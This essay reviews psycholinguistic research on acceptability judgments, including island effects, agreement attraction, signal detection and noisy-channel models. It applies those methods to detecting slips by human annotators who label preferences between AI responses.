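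Measuring how well judgments agree when the same people repeat them, and when new people make them, helps to separate noise from real differences between people. Lapses of attention affect both kinds of agreement, but differences in dialect or in how people use the scale affect only the second. For the five-point scale, the two kinds of agreement were similar, so differences between people seem to have played only a small part. The same method could be useful for preference labels. If annotators agree with their own earlier labels much more often than with one another's, their disagreements are not just random noise.

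Preference labels usually come from a choice between two responses, and Langsford and colleagues tested a similar task. When participants chose between the two sentences in each pair, only 11 pairs showed no significant difference, compared with 24 for the five-point scale. But the choices contradicted the linguists on 14 pairs, while no other method contradicted them on more than two. Most of these contradictions probably reflected small but real effects that the other methods missed. A few may have come from showing the sentences side by side. For example, people chose "There are leaves green" over "There are leaves burnt", perhaps because the contrast made them notice how well "green" goes with "leaves". Methods that showed the sentences separately favoured "burnt". An annotator comparing two responses may likewise base her choice on something she would hardly have noticed if she had read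 each response alone.

Linguists guard against such accidents by testing many sentences of the same type, but this doesn't remove slips that people make consistently, such as rejecting the rat sentence.

### Giving people more time

The word "ever" usually needs a negative word, such as "no", that applies to the clause containing "ever". "No authors that the critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" is therefore fine, but "The authors that the critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" is not. Changing "the critics" to "no critics" in the second sentence shouldn't help, because "no" then applies only to the clause about recommending. Yet when people have to judge sentences quickly, they accept the version with "no critics" more often than the version with "the critics".

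In a typical speeded task, the words appear one at a time, and participants then have two or three seconds to answer. Parker and Phillips (2016) found that the illusion disappears when people can take as long as they like. Zhang and Gibson made the same comparison in all six of their untimed experiments and never found the illusion. In five of the six, people rated the version with "no critics" slightly lower than the version with "the critics". This is good evidence that the illusion is a slip, because speakers who have enough time reject the sentence without being told the rule.

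It is less clear that time itself makes the difference. In speeded tasks, participants usually answer yes or no about words that have already disappeared, while Zhang and Gibson's participants used a seven-point scale and could reread the sentence as well as think about it. Parker and Phillips also removed the illusion without giving people more time, by putting more words between "no" and "ever", as in "The journalists that no editors recommended thought that readers would ever understand". If hurrying were the whole explanation, the longer sentence should have been no easier to judge.

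Extra time does not always correct a slip, either. The rat sentence still sounds terrible after a minute's thought, and one variant of the "ever" illusion, with "many authors that few critics recommended", persists even when people have unlimited time. Extra time may sometimes even make judgments worse. Huang and Ferreira (2020) warn in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* that people asked about grammaticality are likely to fall back on rules they learned at school. Someone who says "Who did you talk to?" every day may decide, on reflection, that only "To whom did you talk?" is correct. Similarly, an annotator with plenty of time may persuade herself to choose the response that seems most responsible, even though she would never want to receive it.

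### Comparing fuller and simpler versions

Another way to find slips is to remove something that a sentence needs and see whether anyone objects. Gibson and Thomas (1999) did this with doubly centre-embedded sentences. A shortened version of their example is "The novel that the author who the publisher had fired had typed was banned". The publisher had fired the author, the author had typed the novel, and the novel was banned. They removed each of the three verb phrases in turn:

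- Without the first: "The novel that the author who the publisher had typed was banned."
- Without the second: "The novel that the author who the publisher had fired was banned."
- Without the third: "The novel that the author who the publisher had fired had typed."

People rated the sentence without "had typed" higher than the other two incomplete sentences, and no worse than the complete one. Huang and Phillips note in *When missing NPs make double center-embedding sentences acceptable* that a later study by Frank and Ernst found that people preferred the sentence without "had typed" to the complete one.

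English speakers require the middle verb, but in the longer sentence they fail to notice that it is missing. It is implausible that English allows a writer to leave it out, because "The novel that the author was banned" also lacks a verb for the author and is obviously wrong. If people had instead found all these sentences so hard that they gave up and rated them equally badly, removing the first or third verb phrase shouldn't have made the ratings worse.

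The illusion also occurs in French and Spanish, but comparable sentences don't produce it in German or Dutch, whether researchers measure reading times or ask for unhurried ratings. Some other kinds of double embedding do produce it in German. The usual explanation is practice. German and Dutch put the verb at the end of a subordinate clause, so their speakers are used to waiting for verbs and to meeting several in a row. Huang and Phillips found that this explanation has trouble with Mandarin, whose speakers accept similar sentences that lack a noun phrase. Their computer simulation of a practice-based account wrongly predicted that Mandarin speakers would notice the error.

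Whatever the explanation, both English and German require the missing verb, so the difference in ratings doesn't reflect a difference in what the two grammars allow. Groups of annotators can differ in the same way. If accountants reject the faulty recipe and poets accept it, the accountants may just be quicker to spot a wrong number, rather than care more about correct quantities.

A developer could try the simpler-version test on the recipes by removing the friendly prose and showing annotators only the ingredient lists. If an annotator now picks the correct list, she presumably cares about the quantities, but that doesn't prove her original choice was a slip. She may have noticed the error and accepted it, like the annotator who forgives a wrong date in a charming toast. A missing verb is an error in a sentence of any length, whereas how much a flaw in a response matters can depend on what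 else the response offers.

### Repeated exposure

Practice might also reveal slips. People who reject a sentence because it is hard to process should accept it more often with practice, while people whose grammar forbids it should keep rejecting it. Snyder (2000) asked people for yes-or-no judgments on several types of question that linguists consider ungrammatical, such as "What does Mary wonder whether John bought?" By the end of the session, participants accepted some types more often than at the start, but not others.

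Sprouse (2009) suspected that the participants were evening out their answers. Most of Snyder's sentences were bad, so accurate answers would have been mostly "no". People tend to expect a mixture of answers, and may start saying "yes" to borderline cases to produce one. When Sprouse used equal numbers of good and bad sentences, the improvement largely disappeared. Snyder (2022) responded with new experiments in which ratings again improved for a small and stable set of sentence types.

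Brown, Fanselow and colleagues (2021) offer a third explanation, based on ratings of questions in English and German. Middling ratings rose early in the session regardless of sentence type, even for fillers, then levelled off below full acceptability. This suggests that ratings of some bad sentences rise mainly because the sentences were borderline to begin with, so the rise is weak evidence about whether grammar or processing made them borderline.

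Even if only certain types improved, practice could be changing people's standards rather than helping them apply the standards they already had. Annotators who read hundreds of responses ending in a bulleted summary may come to like them, in which case their earlier, lower ratings would not have been performance errors.

### Separating sensitivity from a lean towards "yes"

Someone who accepts many bad sentences may have trouble noticing errors, or may just be reluctant to say "no". Huang and Ferreira separate these possibilities using signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study memory. Let H be the proportion of good sentences that a participant accepts and F the proportion of bad sentences that she accepts. The function z converts each proportion to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Her sensitivity, d′, and her bias, c, are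 then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means a participant is better at telling good sentences from bad ones, and a negative c means she leans towards answering "yes". In Huang and Ferreira's example, a participant accepts 20 out of 25 good sentences and 10 out of 25 bad ones, so her d′ is about 1.10 and her c is about −0.29. Someone with the same sensitivity but no bias would accept about 71% of the good sentences and 29% of the bad ones. The participant's 40% acceptance rate for bad sentences therefore makes her look worse at spotting errors than she is.

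This distinction matters in a long-running argument about verb agreement. "The apprentice of the chefs were experienced" is ungrammatical because there is only one apprentice, but people often accept it, apparently because "chefs" is plural. Wagers, Lau and Phillips reported that a plural like "chefs" led people to accept ungrammatical sentences but not to reject grammatical ones, such as "The apprentice of the chefs was experienced". Many linguists have used this asymmetry as evidence about how memory works during reading.

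Hammerly, Staub and Dillon (2019) argued that a bias towards answering "grammatical" could largely explain the asymmetry. As a made-up example, suppose that people's sense of how right a sentence sounds averages 1 for good sentences and −1 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and that "chefs" moves both averages half a point towards zero. Someone who accepts everything above 0 will accept 15 percentage points fewer good sentences when they contain "chefs", and 15 points more bad ones. Someone with a bias towards "grammatical", who accepts everything above −1, will accept 4 points fewer good sentences and 19 points more bad ones. "Chefs" affects both people's perception equally, but the second person's answers make the effect look much stronger in bad sentences.

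In three experiments, Hammerly, Staub and Dillon varied the instructions and the proportion of ungrammatical fillers to make participants less inclined to say "yes". As this bias weakened, the asymmetry shrank or disappeared, and participants rejected more grammatical sentences.

Later work has made this explanation less convincing. In *Response Bias Manipulation in Turkish Agreement Attraction*, Türk and Logacev (2021) tried the same manipulations on 114 Turkish speakers and failed to change their bias, although participants who already leaned towards "no" did show the more symmetrical pattern. In *Novel analysis of response bias challenges representational accounts in attraction*, Turk and Logacev (2023) pointed out that the original study had estimated bias partly from the sentences designed to fool people, so participants who were fooled would also look biased. When Turk and Logacev estimated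 bias from the fillers alone, the pattern in the original data no longer depended on bias.

Parker (2025), in *The Grammatical Asymmetry Revisited*, reviewed more than ninety experiments and found strong support for the asymmetry. He suggests that changing the proportion of bad fillers may affect how readers retrieve words from memory, as well as how readily they say "yes". If so, Hammerly, Staub and Dillon may have caused the symmetry they found by changing that proportion.

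People seem to misjudge both good and bad sentences, but they misjudge bad ones more often, and a bias towards answering "yes" exaggerates this asymmetry. *Reassessing the grammaticality asymmetry in agreement attraction* (Hammerly, Dillon and Wagers, 2019) again found that the asymmetry varied with bias, but a small asymmetry remained among people with no bias. *Representation distortion contributes to agreement attraction in comprehension* (Keshev, Cartner and colleagues, 2026) reports partial evidence from four experiments that people misjudge good sentences too.

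Using this method on annotators would raise two further problems. To calculate d′, someone has to decide in advance which answers are right. If the developers decide and favour gentle feedback, the man who prefers blunt answers will appear to have poor sensitivity. A bias can also reflect a value. An annotator checking responses for harmful content may say "harmful" whenever she is unsure, because she thinks missing a dangerous response is worse than rejecting a safe one. Correcting for her bias would remove that judgment from the data.

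### A matching experiment for preference labels

A developer could adapt these methods to test whether choices like the faulty recipe are slips. She would need many pairs on different subjects, each with one response that is pleasant to read but contains an error annotators can check. In some filler pairs, the pleasant response would also be the correct one, so that annotators don't learn to distrust good prose.

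Annotators would first judge each pair under a tight time limit. Some weeks later, they would judge it again with no limit, and then once more after reading a note that points out the decisive difference, such as "One recipe divides the quantities by four, and the other divides them by three." The note shouldn't reveal which is right. Another group would make the first two judgments under the time limit, to show how often people change their answers without extra time.

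Each pair would also need to appear in both orders, with different annotators seeing different orders. Suppose that, under time pressure, 80% choose the faulty recipe when it comes first and 50% choose it when it comes second. The odds in its favour are 4 to 1 in the first order and 1 to 1 in the second. If position changes the odds by the same factor in both orders, coming first doubles them and coming second halves them. Without any position effect, the odds would be 2 to 1, meaning about 67% would still choose the faulty recipe, so order alone can't explain its popularity.

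| Fast choice | Slow choice | Choice after the note | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Correct | Correct | A slip |
| Faulty | Faulty | Correct | A slip that time alone doesn't fix, missing knowledge, or the influence of the note |
| Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | A real preference, or an error she still doesn't understand |
| Correct | Faulty | Correct | Overthinking, or an unstable preference |
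| Whichever comes first | Whichever comes first | Correct | Order bias that the note overcomes |

The clearest sign of a slip would be that annotators switch from the faulty response to the correct one when they have more time, before anyone mentions the error. The switch should happen in both orders and be more common than in the group that judged quickly twice, and annotators should stick with the correct response after reading the note. A switch that appears only after the note is weaker evidence, because the note may also act as a hint. To check for this, the developer can add notes about unimportant differences, such as "One response opens with a greeting," to some of the other pairs. If these notes change as many choices as the notes about errors, annotators are probably just following hints.

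The man who prefers blunt feedback would keep choosing it whether he rated quickly or slowly, whichever response he saw first, and even after reading a note about tone, so the developer would have no reason to discount his label.

A developer would learn much more from these results about types of label than about individual labels. An annotator can change her mind about a single pair by chance, which is why linguists test many sentences of each type. Schoenmakers (2025) finds in *How a simple increase in the number of items…* that using more sentences also makes individual participants' scores more reliable. With enough pairs, the developer might learn that hurried choices between recipes often contain slips, or that one annotator is especially prone to them. But the developer still wouldn't know whether that annotator slipped on a particular pair she had judged only once.

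## Island sentences: testing whether low ratings come from grammar or memory

"What do you think that John bought?" is ordinary English. "What do you wonder whether John bought?" is just as long and its meaning is just as clear, but nearly everyone rates it badly. Some linguists think English has a rule against it, and others think it overloads the listener's memory, as the rat sentence does. They have tried to settle this with ratings and memory tests, much as a developer might try to find out whether an unpopular response is worse or just harder to judge.

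### A rule or an overload

In both questions, the listener has to connect "what" to the empty place after "bought". English allows the two to be far apart, as in "What does Bill claim that Sarah believes that Susan thinks that John bought?" But the connection fails when the empty place is inside certain structures, such as a clause beginning with "whether". Linguists, following John Ross in 1967, call these structures islands because question words seem to be stranded on them.

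On the grammatical account, speakers know a rule that forbids the connection. In one early version, Chomsky proposed in 1973 that a question word can't cross more than one boundary of certain kinds in a single step.

The memory account, which Kluender and Kutas proposed in 1993 and Hofmeister and Sag later developed, does not require such a rule. On this account, the listener has to keep "what" in mind until she finds its place, while also working through the "whether" clause. She can manage either task alone, but the two together take more memory or attention than most people have.

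### Measuring an island effect

The island question may get a low rating only because it contains two things people slightly dislike, a long connection and a "whether" clause. Sprouse, Caponigro and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental syntax and the variation of island effects in English and Italian*, use four kinds of sentence to separate this explanation from the possibility that something special is wrong with the question. The ratings below are z-scores. The last is close to the average they report, and the other three are made up to match the size of the effect they found.

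| Sentence | Connection | Island | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who thinks that John bought a car? | Short | No | 0.95 |
| What do you think that John bought? | Long | No | 0.75 |
| Who wonders whether John bought a car? | Short | Yes | 0.85 |
| What do you wonder whether John bought? | Long | Yes | −0.50 |

A long connection alone costs 0.20, and a "whether" clause alone costs 0.10. If the costs simply added up, the last question would get 0.65. It actually gets −0.50, which is 1.15 lower. Linguists call this extra drop the difference-of-differences score, because it equals the cost of the island in the long sentences minus its cost in the short ones:

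(0.75 − (−0.50)) − (0.95 − 0.85) = 1.25 − 0.10 = 1.15

A positive score means that the effect is super-additive, with the two features together lowering the rating by more than the sum of the drops they cause separately. The subtraction also removes some irrelevant influences. If people dislike the verb "wonder", for example, the ratings of both sentences that contain it will fall by the same amount, and the score won't change.

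Some sentences get very low ratings without showing an island effect. Linguists had assumed that sentences like "I called the client who the secretary worries if the lawyer insults" were island violations. These sentences averaged about −0.75, lower than the "whether" question, but their difference-of-differences score was only 0.01. Sprouse and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found no effect. People disliked the sentences because they combined a long connection with an awkward clause, and the separate effects of these two features explained the whole rating.

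A positive score is harder to interpret because it could come from either a grammatical rule that forbids only the fourth kind of sentence or a limited memory. If a listener has ten units of memory, and the connection takes six and the clause takes seven, she can handle either one but not both. Sprouse and colleagues acknowledge that both explanations fit, but for their study they adopt the standard assumption that the cause is grammatical.

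### Do people with better memories mind less?

If islands overload memory, people with better memories should be less bothered by them. Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips (2012) tested this prediction on more than three hundred English speakers, using four types of island. *The Role of Individual Differences in the Acceptability of Island Violations* (Aldosari, 2015) describes the first experiment in detail. The 142 participants rated sentences on a seven-point scale and took a serial-recall test, in which they heard eight words, including "bagel", "humor" and "tulip", and tried to repeat them in order. They did this ten times with the same words in different orders.

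The second experiment used magnitude estimation, in which people rate each sentence relative to a reference sentence. It also added an n-back test, in which people say whether each item in a series matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. All four types of island produced super-additive effects, but Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips found no evidence that people with better memory scores showed smaller effects. They concluded that island effects were more likely to come from grammar than from limited memory.

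Hofmeister, Staum Casasanto and Sag (2012), in *How do individual cognitive differences relate to acceptability judgments*, replied that nobody had shown that these two memory tests predict ratings of any sentence that is hard but clearly grammatical. Everyone agrees that memory matters for those sentences, so if the tests can't detect its role there, they can't rule it out for island sentences.

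They also disputed the result itself. In the first experiment, memory scores were significantly related to the size of the effect for three of the four types of island. Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips had set these relationships aside because the memory scores explained so little of the variation between people. With 142 participants, a correlation of about 0.17 is enough for statistical significance, but it explains only 3% of the variation. That would be an odd basis for attributing islands mainly to memory.

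But a weak correlation can also come from poor measurement. In the English and Italian experiments, each participant rated only two sentences of each kind. A participant's difference-of-differences score combines the average ratings for four kinds of sentence, so its random error is about 1.4 times as large as the error in a single rating. If only half the variation in both these scores and the memory scores were real, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2.

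In their second reply, *Misapplying working-memory tests* (2012), Hofmeister, Staum Casasanto and Sag report that Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips responded that other memory tests would probably have given similar results, and that the naturalness of the test sentences had little to do with the debate. Hofmeister and his co-authors thought it was premature to argue about whether memory tests are interchangeable when it was unclear whether any of them reliably predicts ratings of hard sentences.

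They also pointed to a result Sprouse presented in 2009, in which people with lower memory scores gave higher ratings to sentences with several centre-embeddings. A memory limit predicts the opposite. If failing to find the expected relationship shows that grammar is responsible, then English grammar must forbid the rat sentence, which almost no linguist believes. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from these memory tests, but it doesn't show that memory causes island effects.

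### Trying the test on sentences with a known cause

Hofmeister, Staum Casasanto and Sag (2014), in *Processing effects in linguistic judgment data*, then ran the missing check. They gave 32 Stanford students sentences that are grammatical but hard to follow, and measured each student's reading span, the number of words someone can remember while also reading sentences. The easiest version began "The nurse from the clinic supervised the administrator who scolded the medic". The hardest began "The administrator who the nurse who was from the clinic supervised scolded the medic".

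The hard version changes the easy one by adding "who was" after "nurse" and moving "the administrator" to the front. In Hofmeister and colleagues' statistical model, the first change alone lowered ratings by about 0.10 and the second alone by about 0.04. Together they lowered ratings by about 0.58, about four times the sum of their separate effects. Nobody thinks English has a rule against this combination, so difficulty alone can produce a super-additive effect.

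They also tried combining two grammatical errors, as in a sentence that began "The friend who visit Sue asked she". "Visit" alone lowered ratings by about 0.64 and "she" alone by about 0.86, but together they lowered ratings by only about 1.23, less than the sum of 1.50. A further experiment put both errors on the same word, in case errors compound only when they are close together, and again found no super-additive effect. Casasanto, Hofmeister and Sag (2010) had predicted this contrast in *Understanding acceptability judgments*, an earlier report on some of these experiments. They argued that processing difficulties can compound because they use up the same limited resources, whereas breaking one rule doesn't make breaking another any worse.

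Sprouse and colleagues took a super-additive effect to suggest a grammatical rule, while Casasanto, Hofmeister and Sag took it to suggest a processing limit. The two positions are more compatible than they look. "The friend who visit Sue asked she" breaks two independent rules, so the grammatical account can predict that the resulting drops in ratings will add up. An island violation would break a single rule that applies only when both features are present, so the same account can predict a super-additive drop.

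Hofmeister and colleagues suggest testing for such a rule by combining each feature with other things that make sentences hard. If long connections and "whether" clauses also compound with unrelated difficulties, a special rule against this one combination becomes less plausible.

Reading span scores, which ran from about 10 to 20, also predicted ratings of the hard sentences. Students who scored six points higher rated sentences with "the administrator" at the front about 0.6 higher, compared with 0.06 for the other sentences. But when the same 32 students rated sentences with grammatical errors, such as "They couldn't remember which lawyer had defending the elderly man", those with higher reading spans gave lower ratings, perhaps because they were better at noticing the error. General generosity therefore doesn't explain why they rated the hard sentences higher.

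This is good evidence that reading span can help separate difficulty from error, but it isn't quite the check that the island debate needed. Sprouse, Wagers and Phillips asked whether memory predicts the size of the super-additive effect. In the nurse sentences it didn't, since the estimated effect changed by only 0.005 for each point of reading span. With 32 people, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial relationship. Still, the comparison used for islands would have missed memory's role even in these sentences.

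The relationship with reading span also disappeared when sentences became extremely hard. In another experiment, 28 students rated sentences containing clauses such as "which politician a reporter that Nancy trusted wrote that Robert bribed". Reading span predicted ratings of easier versions but not of these, presumably because these were too hard for everyone. Waters and Caplan had found no relationship between reading span and judgments of a different kind of hard sentence, which readers first interpret with the wrong structure and then have to reinterpret. Hofmeister and colleagues suggest that this kind of difficulty may depend less on memory, and that Waters and Caplan lost information by sorting people into three broad groups.

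All this makes it hard to prove that grammar plays no part in a low rating. Hofmeister and colleagues think it is easier to show that difficulty isn't the explanation, by finding a change that makes a sentence easier to read but less acceptable. A simplified version of their example is "I wish that if I fell ill that my children would help me". People read "my children" faster when the extra "that" comes before it, but they rate the sentence lower. An annotator who finds gentle feedback easier to read but keeps choosing the blunt version similarly gives evidence that she isn't just picking whatever takes less effort.

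### Later tests of the memory account

Later studies used other memory tests and got similar results. Aldosari gave 82 native English speakers an operation-span test, in which people remember items while doing arithmetic, and found no relationship between their scores and island effects. He also tested 72 learners of English whose native language, Najdi Arabic, doesn't move question words in this way. They disliked island violations too, and their memory scores didn't predict how much.

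Pham, Covey and colleagues designed their study, *Investigating the relationship between individual differences and island sensitivity* (2020), with Hofmeister's criticisms in mind. They tested 102 native speakers on the same four types of island, but presented the questions in context to make them seem more natural. They measured reading span, counting span and performance on a number Stroop task, which tests whether people can ignore distracting information. The island effects were strong, and individual abilities did not strongly affect them. Pham and colleagues concluded that islands come from grammar.

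This is better evidence than the 2012 result, because reading span does predict ratings of some hard sentences. But the nurse experiment linked reading span to the ratings themselves, not to the size of a super-additive effect. And if island questions overload everyone, as the hardest sentences about politicians seem to, even a perfect memory test would show no relationship.

Studies of reading avoid some of these problems. Phillips (2006), whose experiment Aldosari describes, used the fact that English sometimes allows an empty place inside an island if another empty place follows outside it. In "What did the attempt to repair ultimately damage?", "what" is the object of both "repair" and "damage". Phillips had people read sentences about which high school students "the proposal to expand" something would motivate. Readers slowed down at "expand", apparently because they had tried to make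 "students" its object and you can't expand students. They didn't slow down when the wording was "the proposal that expanded", which doesn't allow an empty place inside the island even if another follows. If islands simply overloaded memory, readers shouldn't have attempted the connection in either case.

*Individual Cognitive Measures and Working Memory Accounts of Syntactic Island Phenomena*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, examined "whether" islands using ratings, reading times and brain responses. Participants gave island violations the lowest ratings, but their brain responses showed no processing difficulty large enough to explain the ratings. They seemed able to work out the structure and dislike it anyway. The dissertation found no direct support for the grammatical account either.

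Experiments that change the question word have produced more confusing results. Hofmeister and Sag found that people read island violations faster, and rated them higher, when the sentences used a fuller phrase such as "which employee" instead of "who". They took this as support for the memory account, because a fuller phrase should be easier to remember. Aldosari reports a reply by Goodall, who found that fuller phrases improved ordinary questions about as much as island violations. If fuller phrases help by relieving an overloaded memory, they should improve island violations more, because those are the sentences that are supposed to overload it.

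Sprouse and colleagues found something closer to that pattern in their English experiments. With phrases like "which car", the average rating of "whether" violations rose from about −0.5 to nearly 0, and the difference-of-differences score fell from 1.15 to about 0.6. The three acceptable kinds of sentence hardly changed. But two other types of island didn't improve at all, which a general memory-based account would have to explain.

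Overall, the evidence favours a grammatical explanation for most of the island effect. Phillips's result is the hardest for the memory account to explain. The lack of correlations is weaker evidence, because researchers can fail to find a relationship for many reasons.

Morgan (2021), in *The that-trace effect and island boundary-gap effect are the same*, uses individual differences as positive evidence instead. People dislike both "the patient that I think that took the pill" and "the patient that I wonder when took the pill", and linguists had long suspected a common cause. In an experiment with 104 participants, Morgan measured how strongly each person showed each effect, using other sentences to remove differences in how people rate sentences generally. People who showed one effect strongly also tended to show the other strongly. A shared cause would produce this correlation, so the argument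 doesn't depend on a null result.

### A length-by-error design for preference labels

Developers could use the same design to find out whether long responses hide errors from annotators. Suppose every annotator compares a warmly written recipe with the same stilted but correct alternative. The warm recipe has four versions, since it can be short or long and correct or faulty. Each annotator sees only one version of a recipe, and the errors are equally serious in the short and long versions.

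Imagine that annotators choose the warm recipe this often:

| Warm recipe | Correct | Faulty | Cost of the error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Long | 75% | 60% | 0.7 |

The difference-of-differences score is 1.5, because the error lowers the log-odds much less in a long recipe. This is the opposite of an island effect, in which two features together make a sentence seem worse than expected. Here, length makes a faulty recipe seem better than expected. A liking for long recipes wouldn't explain this, because it would raise the log-odds for both long versions equally and cancel out.

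The developer should choose the scale before collecting the data, because an effect can be super-additive on one scale and additive on another. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% are almost the same size in log-odds, but the first is 23 percentage points and the second is 3. Log-odds are the natural choice for labels because, in the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards.

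Even a large score has two explanations. Annotators may overlook errors in long recipes, which would be a slip. Or they may notice the errors and forgive them because a long recipe offers other things they want, such as tips on storage. To tell these apart, the developer could measure attention separately, for instance by asking annotators to find wrong figures in unrelated passages. These are made-up costs of an error, in log-odds, for the more and less attentive halves of the group:

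| Explanation | More attentive, short | More attentive, long | Less attentive, short | Less attentive, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People overlook errors in long recipes | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| People forgive errors in long recipes | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| People forgive them, and attentive people care more about accuracy | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The first and third explanations predict the same results for long recipes. A developer who tested only long recipes would see that attentive annotators penalize errors more, and might conclude that the others had missed the errors when they actually had different priorities. The short recipes distinguish the two explanations if the errors in them are obvious enough for everyone to notice.

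Before using this design on ordinary labels, the developer should test it on choices whose cause is known. She could ask annotators only which recipe has the right quantities for four people. Charm is then irrelevant, so choosing a faulty recipe is a mistake, and scores on the attention test should predict who makes it in the long versions. She should also try pairs that differ only in an obvious matter of taste, such as whether feedback opens with praise. If the scores predict those choices, the test is measuring something else, such as education or a preference for a particular style.

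The errors should range from easy to very hard to find. If even the most attentive annotators miss an error, it will show no relationship with attention, just as the hardest sentences showed none with reading span. Each annotator would also need to judge many pairs, because a difference-of-differences score based on a few choices would be mostly noise. If there are several kinds of error, the developer could use Morgan's method to check whether the people who miss wrong quantities in long responses also miss wrong dates and contradictions.

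If attention predicts mistakes about quantities but not choices between blunt and gentle feedback, the developer has some reason to treat the two kinds of label differently. If attention doesn't predict even the mistakes about quantities, she needs a better test of attention before she can conclude anything from its failure to predict other labels.

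## Computational models of processing noise

Both sides of the island debate could explain most of the results, partly because neither had specified how much memory a given sentence takes up. A computational model of error has to specify such details, including which mistakes readers make and how often. Researchers can then use it to predict how people will judge untested sentences, and if people judge them differently, the model is wrong.

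### Correcting a damaged sentence

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. *Lossy-Context Surprisal* (Futrell, Gibson and Levy, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. On the noisy-channel account, readers know that writers leave out words and mix up their order, so they work out what the writer probably meant.

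The rule for doing this follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let s be a sentence the writer might have intended and w the words the reader sees. The probability that the writer intends s and the reader sees w equals P(s) × P(w | s). It also equals P(w) × P(s | w). Setting these equal and dividing by P(w) gives Bayes' rule:

P(s | w) = P(s) × P(w | s) / P(w)

P(w) is the same for every candidate sentence, so only the other two terms affect the comparison. The probability of each interpretation is proportional to its prior (how likely anyone was to mean it) times the probability that errors would turn it into the words on the page. With invented numbers, the candle sentence works out like this:

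| Intended sentence | Prior | Probability of producing these words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 16% |
| The mother gave the candle to the daughter | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 73% |
| The mother gave the daughter the candle | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 11% |

The literal reading requires no error, but it is so implausible that a missing "to" is a better explanation. If errors were ten times rarer, the probability of the literal reading would rise to 66%. So the model predicts that people take strange sentences more literally when they trust the writer to be careful. It also predicts that they will not correct "The mother gave the nurse the daughter", because handing a child to a nurse is ordinary. If readers corrected both sentences equally often, that would be evidence against the model.

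An annotator does something similar when she reads "boil the eggs for eight hours" in a recipe as "eight minutes". She has understood what any cook would mean, but if she then prefers that recipe, she rewards a mistake she never noticed.

### Illusions of different strengths

"More students have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine at first, but "more students" must be compared with another number of people, and "I have" doesn't provide one. The problem is obvious in the full version, "More students have been to Russia than I have been to Russia."

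*Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (Zhang, Wang and Shain, 2025) analysed 494 people's ratings of such sentences. The sentences ended in "than I have", "than we have", "than the teachers have" or "than the teacher has". People rated the version with "I" about as highly as a sensible control sentence, and the version with "we" slightly lower. In perceived acceptability, "the teachers" fell 0.88 standard deviations below its control and "the teacher" fell 2.74 below. The control for "I" was rather clumsy ("Many students have been to Russia more than I have"), so matching it doesn't show that the "I" version seemed fully acceptable. Still, the ratings clearly differed between endings, and no earlier theory had explained why.

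To find out how readers might interpret these sentences, Zhang, Wang and Shain asked 199 other people to turn each one into a sensible sentence with as few edits as possible. At least half of the repaired sentences compared how often people had made the trip, as in "Students have been to Russia more than I have". The next most common kind compared numbers of people, as in "More students have been to Russia than teachers have".

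Zhang and colleagues then applied Bayes' rule to every plausible repair. They used a language model's probability for the repaired sentence as the prior. They set the probability of corruption proportional to e^(−d), where d is the number of word changes between the repair and the original, so each extra change makes the error about 2.7 times less likely. Turning "than the teachers have" into "than teachers have" takes one change. Starting from "than the teacher has" takes three, because "teacher" and "has" must also become plural. That makes the error about 7.4 times less likely, which fits the lower ratings for "the teacher".

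They used 857 older ratings to compare several ways of combining the repairs, and averaging the repairs' probabilities worked best. The average also predicted 9,880 new ratings, even after they allowed for how probable the original wording was, how late it appeared in the experiment and how people rated its control. They had set the penalty for changing a word at the start, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the results.

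This is good evidence for the model, but the new ratings came from new people judging the same 120 sentences, so the test doesn't show that the model works for other sentences. Including the average repair raised the probability that the statistical model gave to each person's actual rating by only about 1%. Ratings vary a lot between people, so even a good theory might add little, but most of the variation clearly has other causes.

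The model also often misidentified the most likely repair, choosing ones like "More students have been to Russia more than I have", which people rarely wrote. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their formula makes dropping a single "more" too likely. The model can therefore predict how strong an illusion is but still misidentify what readers think the sentence means.

Ratings of the illusory sentences fell slightly during the experiment, perhaps because people got better at spotting the problem. We would expect such a fall if people had been accepting the sentences by mistake. Snyder found that ratings of some island sentences rose instead.

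### Predicting from an imperfect memory

Readers can also lose words after reading them correctly. Futrell, Gibson and Levy's theory, lossy-context surprisal, concerns how this affects what people expect next. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given what came before, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. People take longer to read words with higher surprisal. Standard surprisal theory assumes that readers remember the earlier words perfectly, whereas lossy-context surprisal assumes that they reconstruct them from an incomplete memory:

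P(next word | memory) = Σ P(context | memory) × P(next word | context)

The sum covers every context the reader might have seen, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one.

In "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient was surprising", the reader should expect another verb after "patient", because "the report" doesn't have one yet. But if she has forgotten "that", she may reconstruct the beginning as "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient", which is already a complete sentence. Suppose a verb has a 50% chance of coming next after the true beginning and a 1% chance after the false one. If she thinks the true beginning is 20% likely, she gives the verb a probability of 10.8%. Its surprisal is then 3.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone with a perfect memory.

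Changing "report" to "fact" should make the verb easier to predict. "That" follows "the fact" about 70% of the time but follows "the report" only about 0.7% of the time, so a reader who has forgotten "that" is more likely to restore it after "fact". If she thinks the true beginning of the sentence is 90% likely, the surprisal of the verb falls to 1.1 bits.

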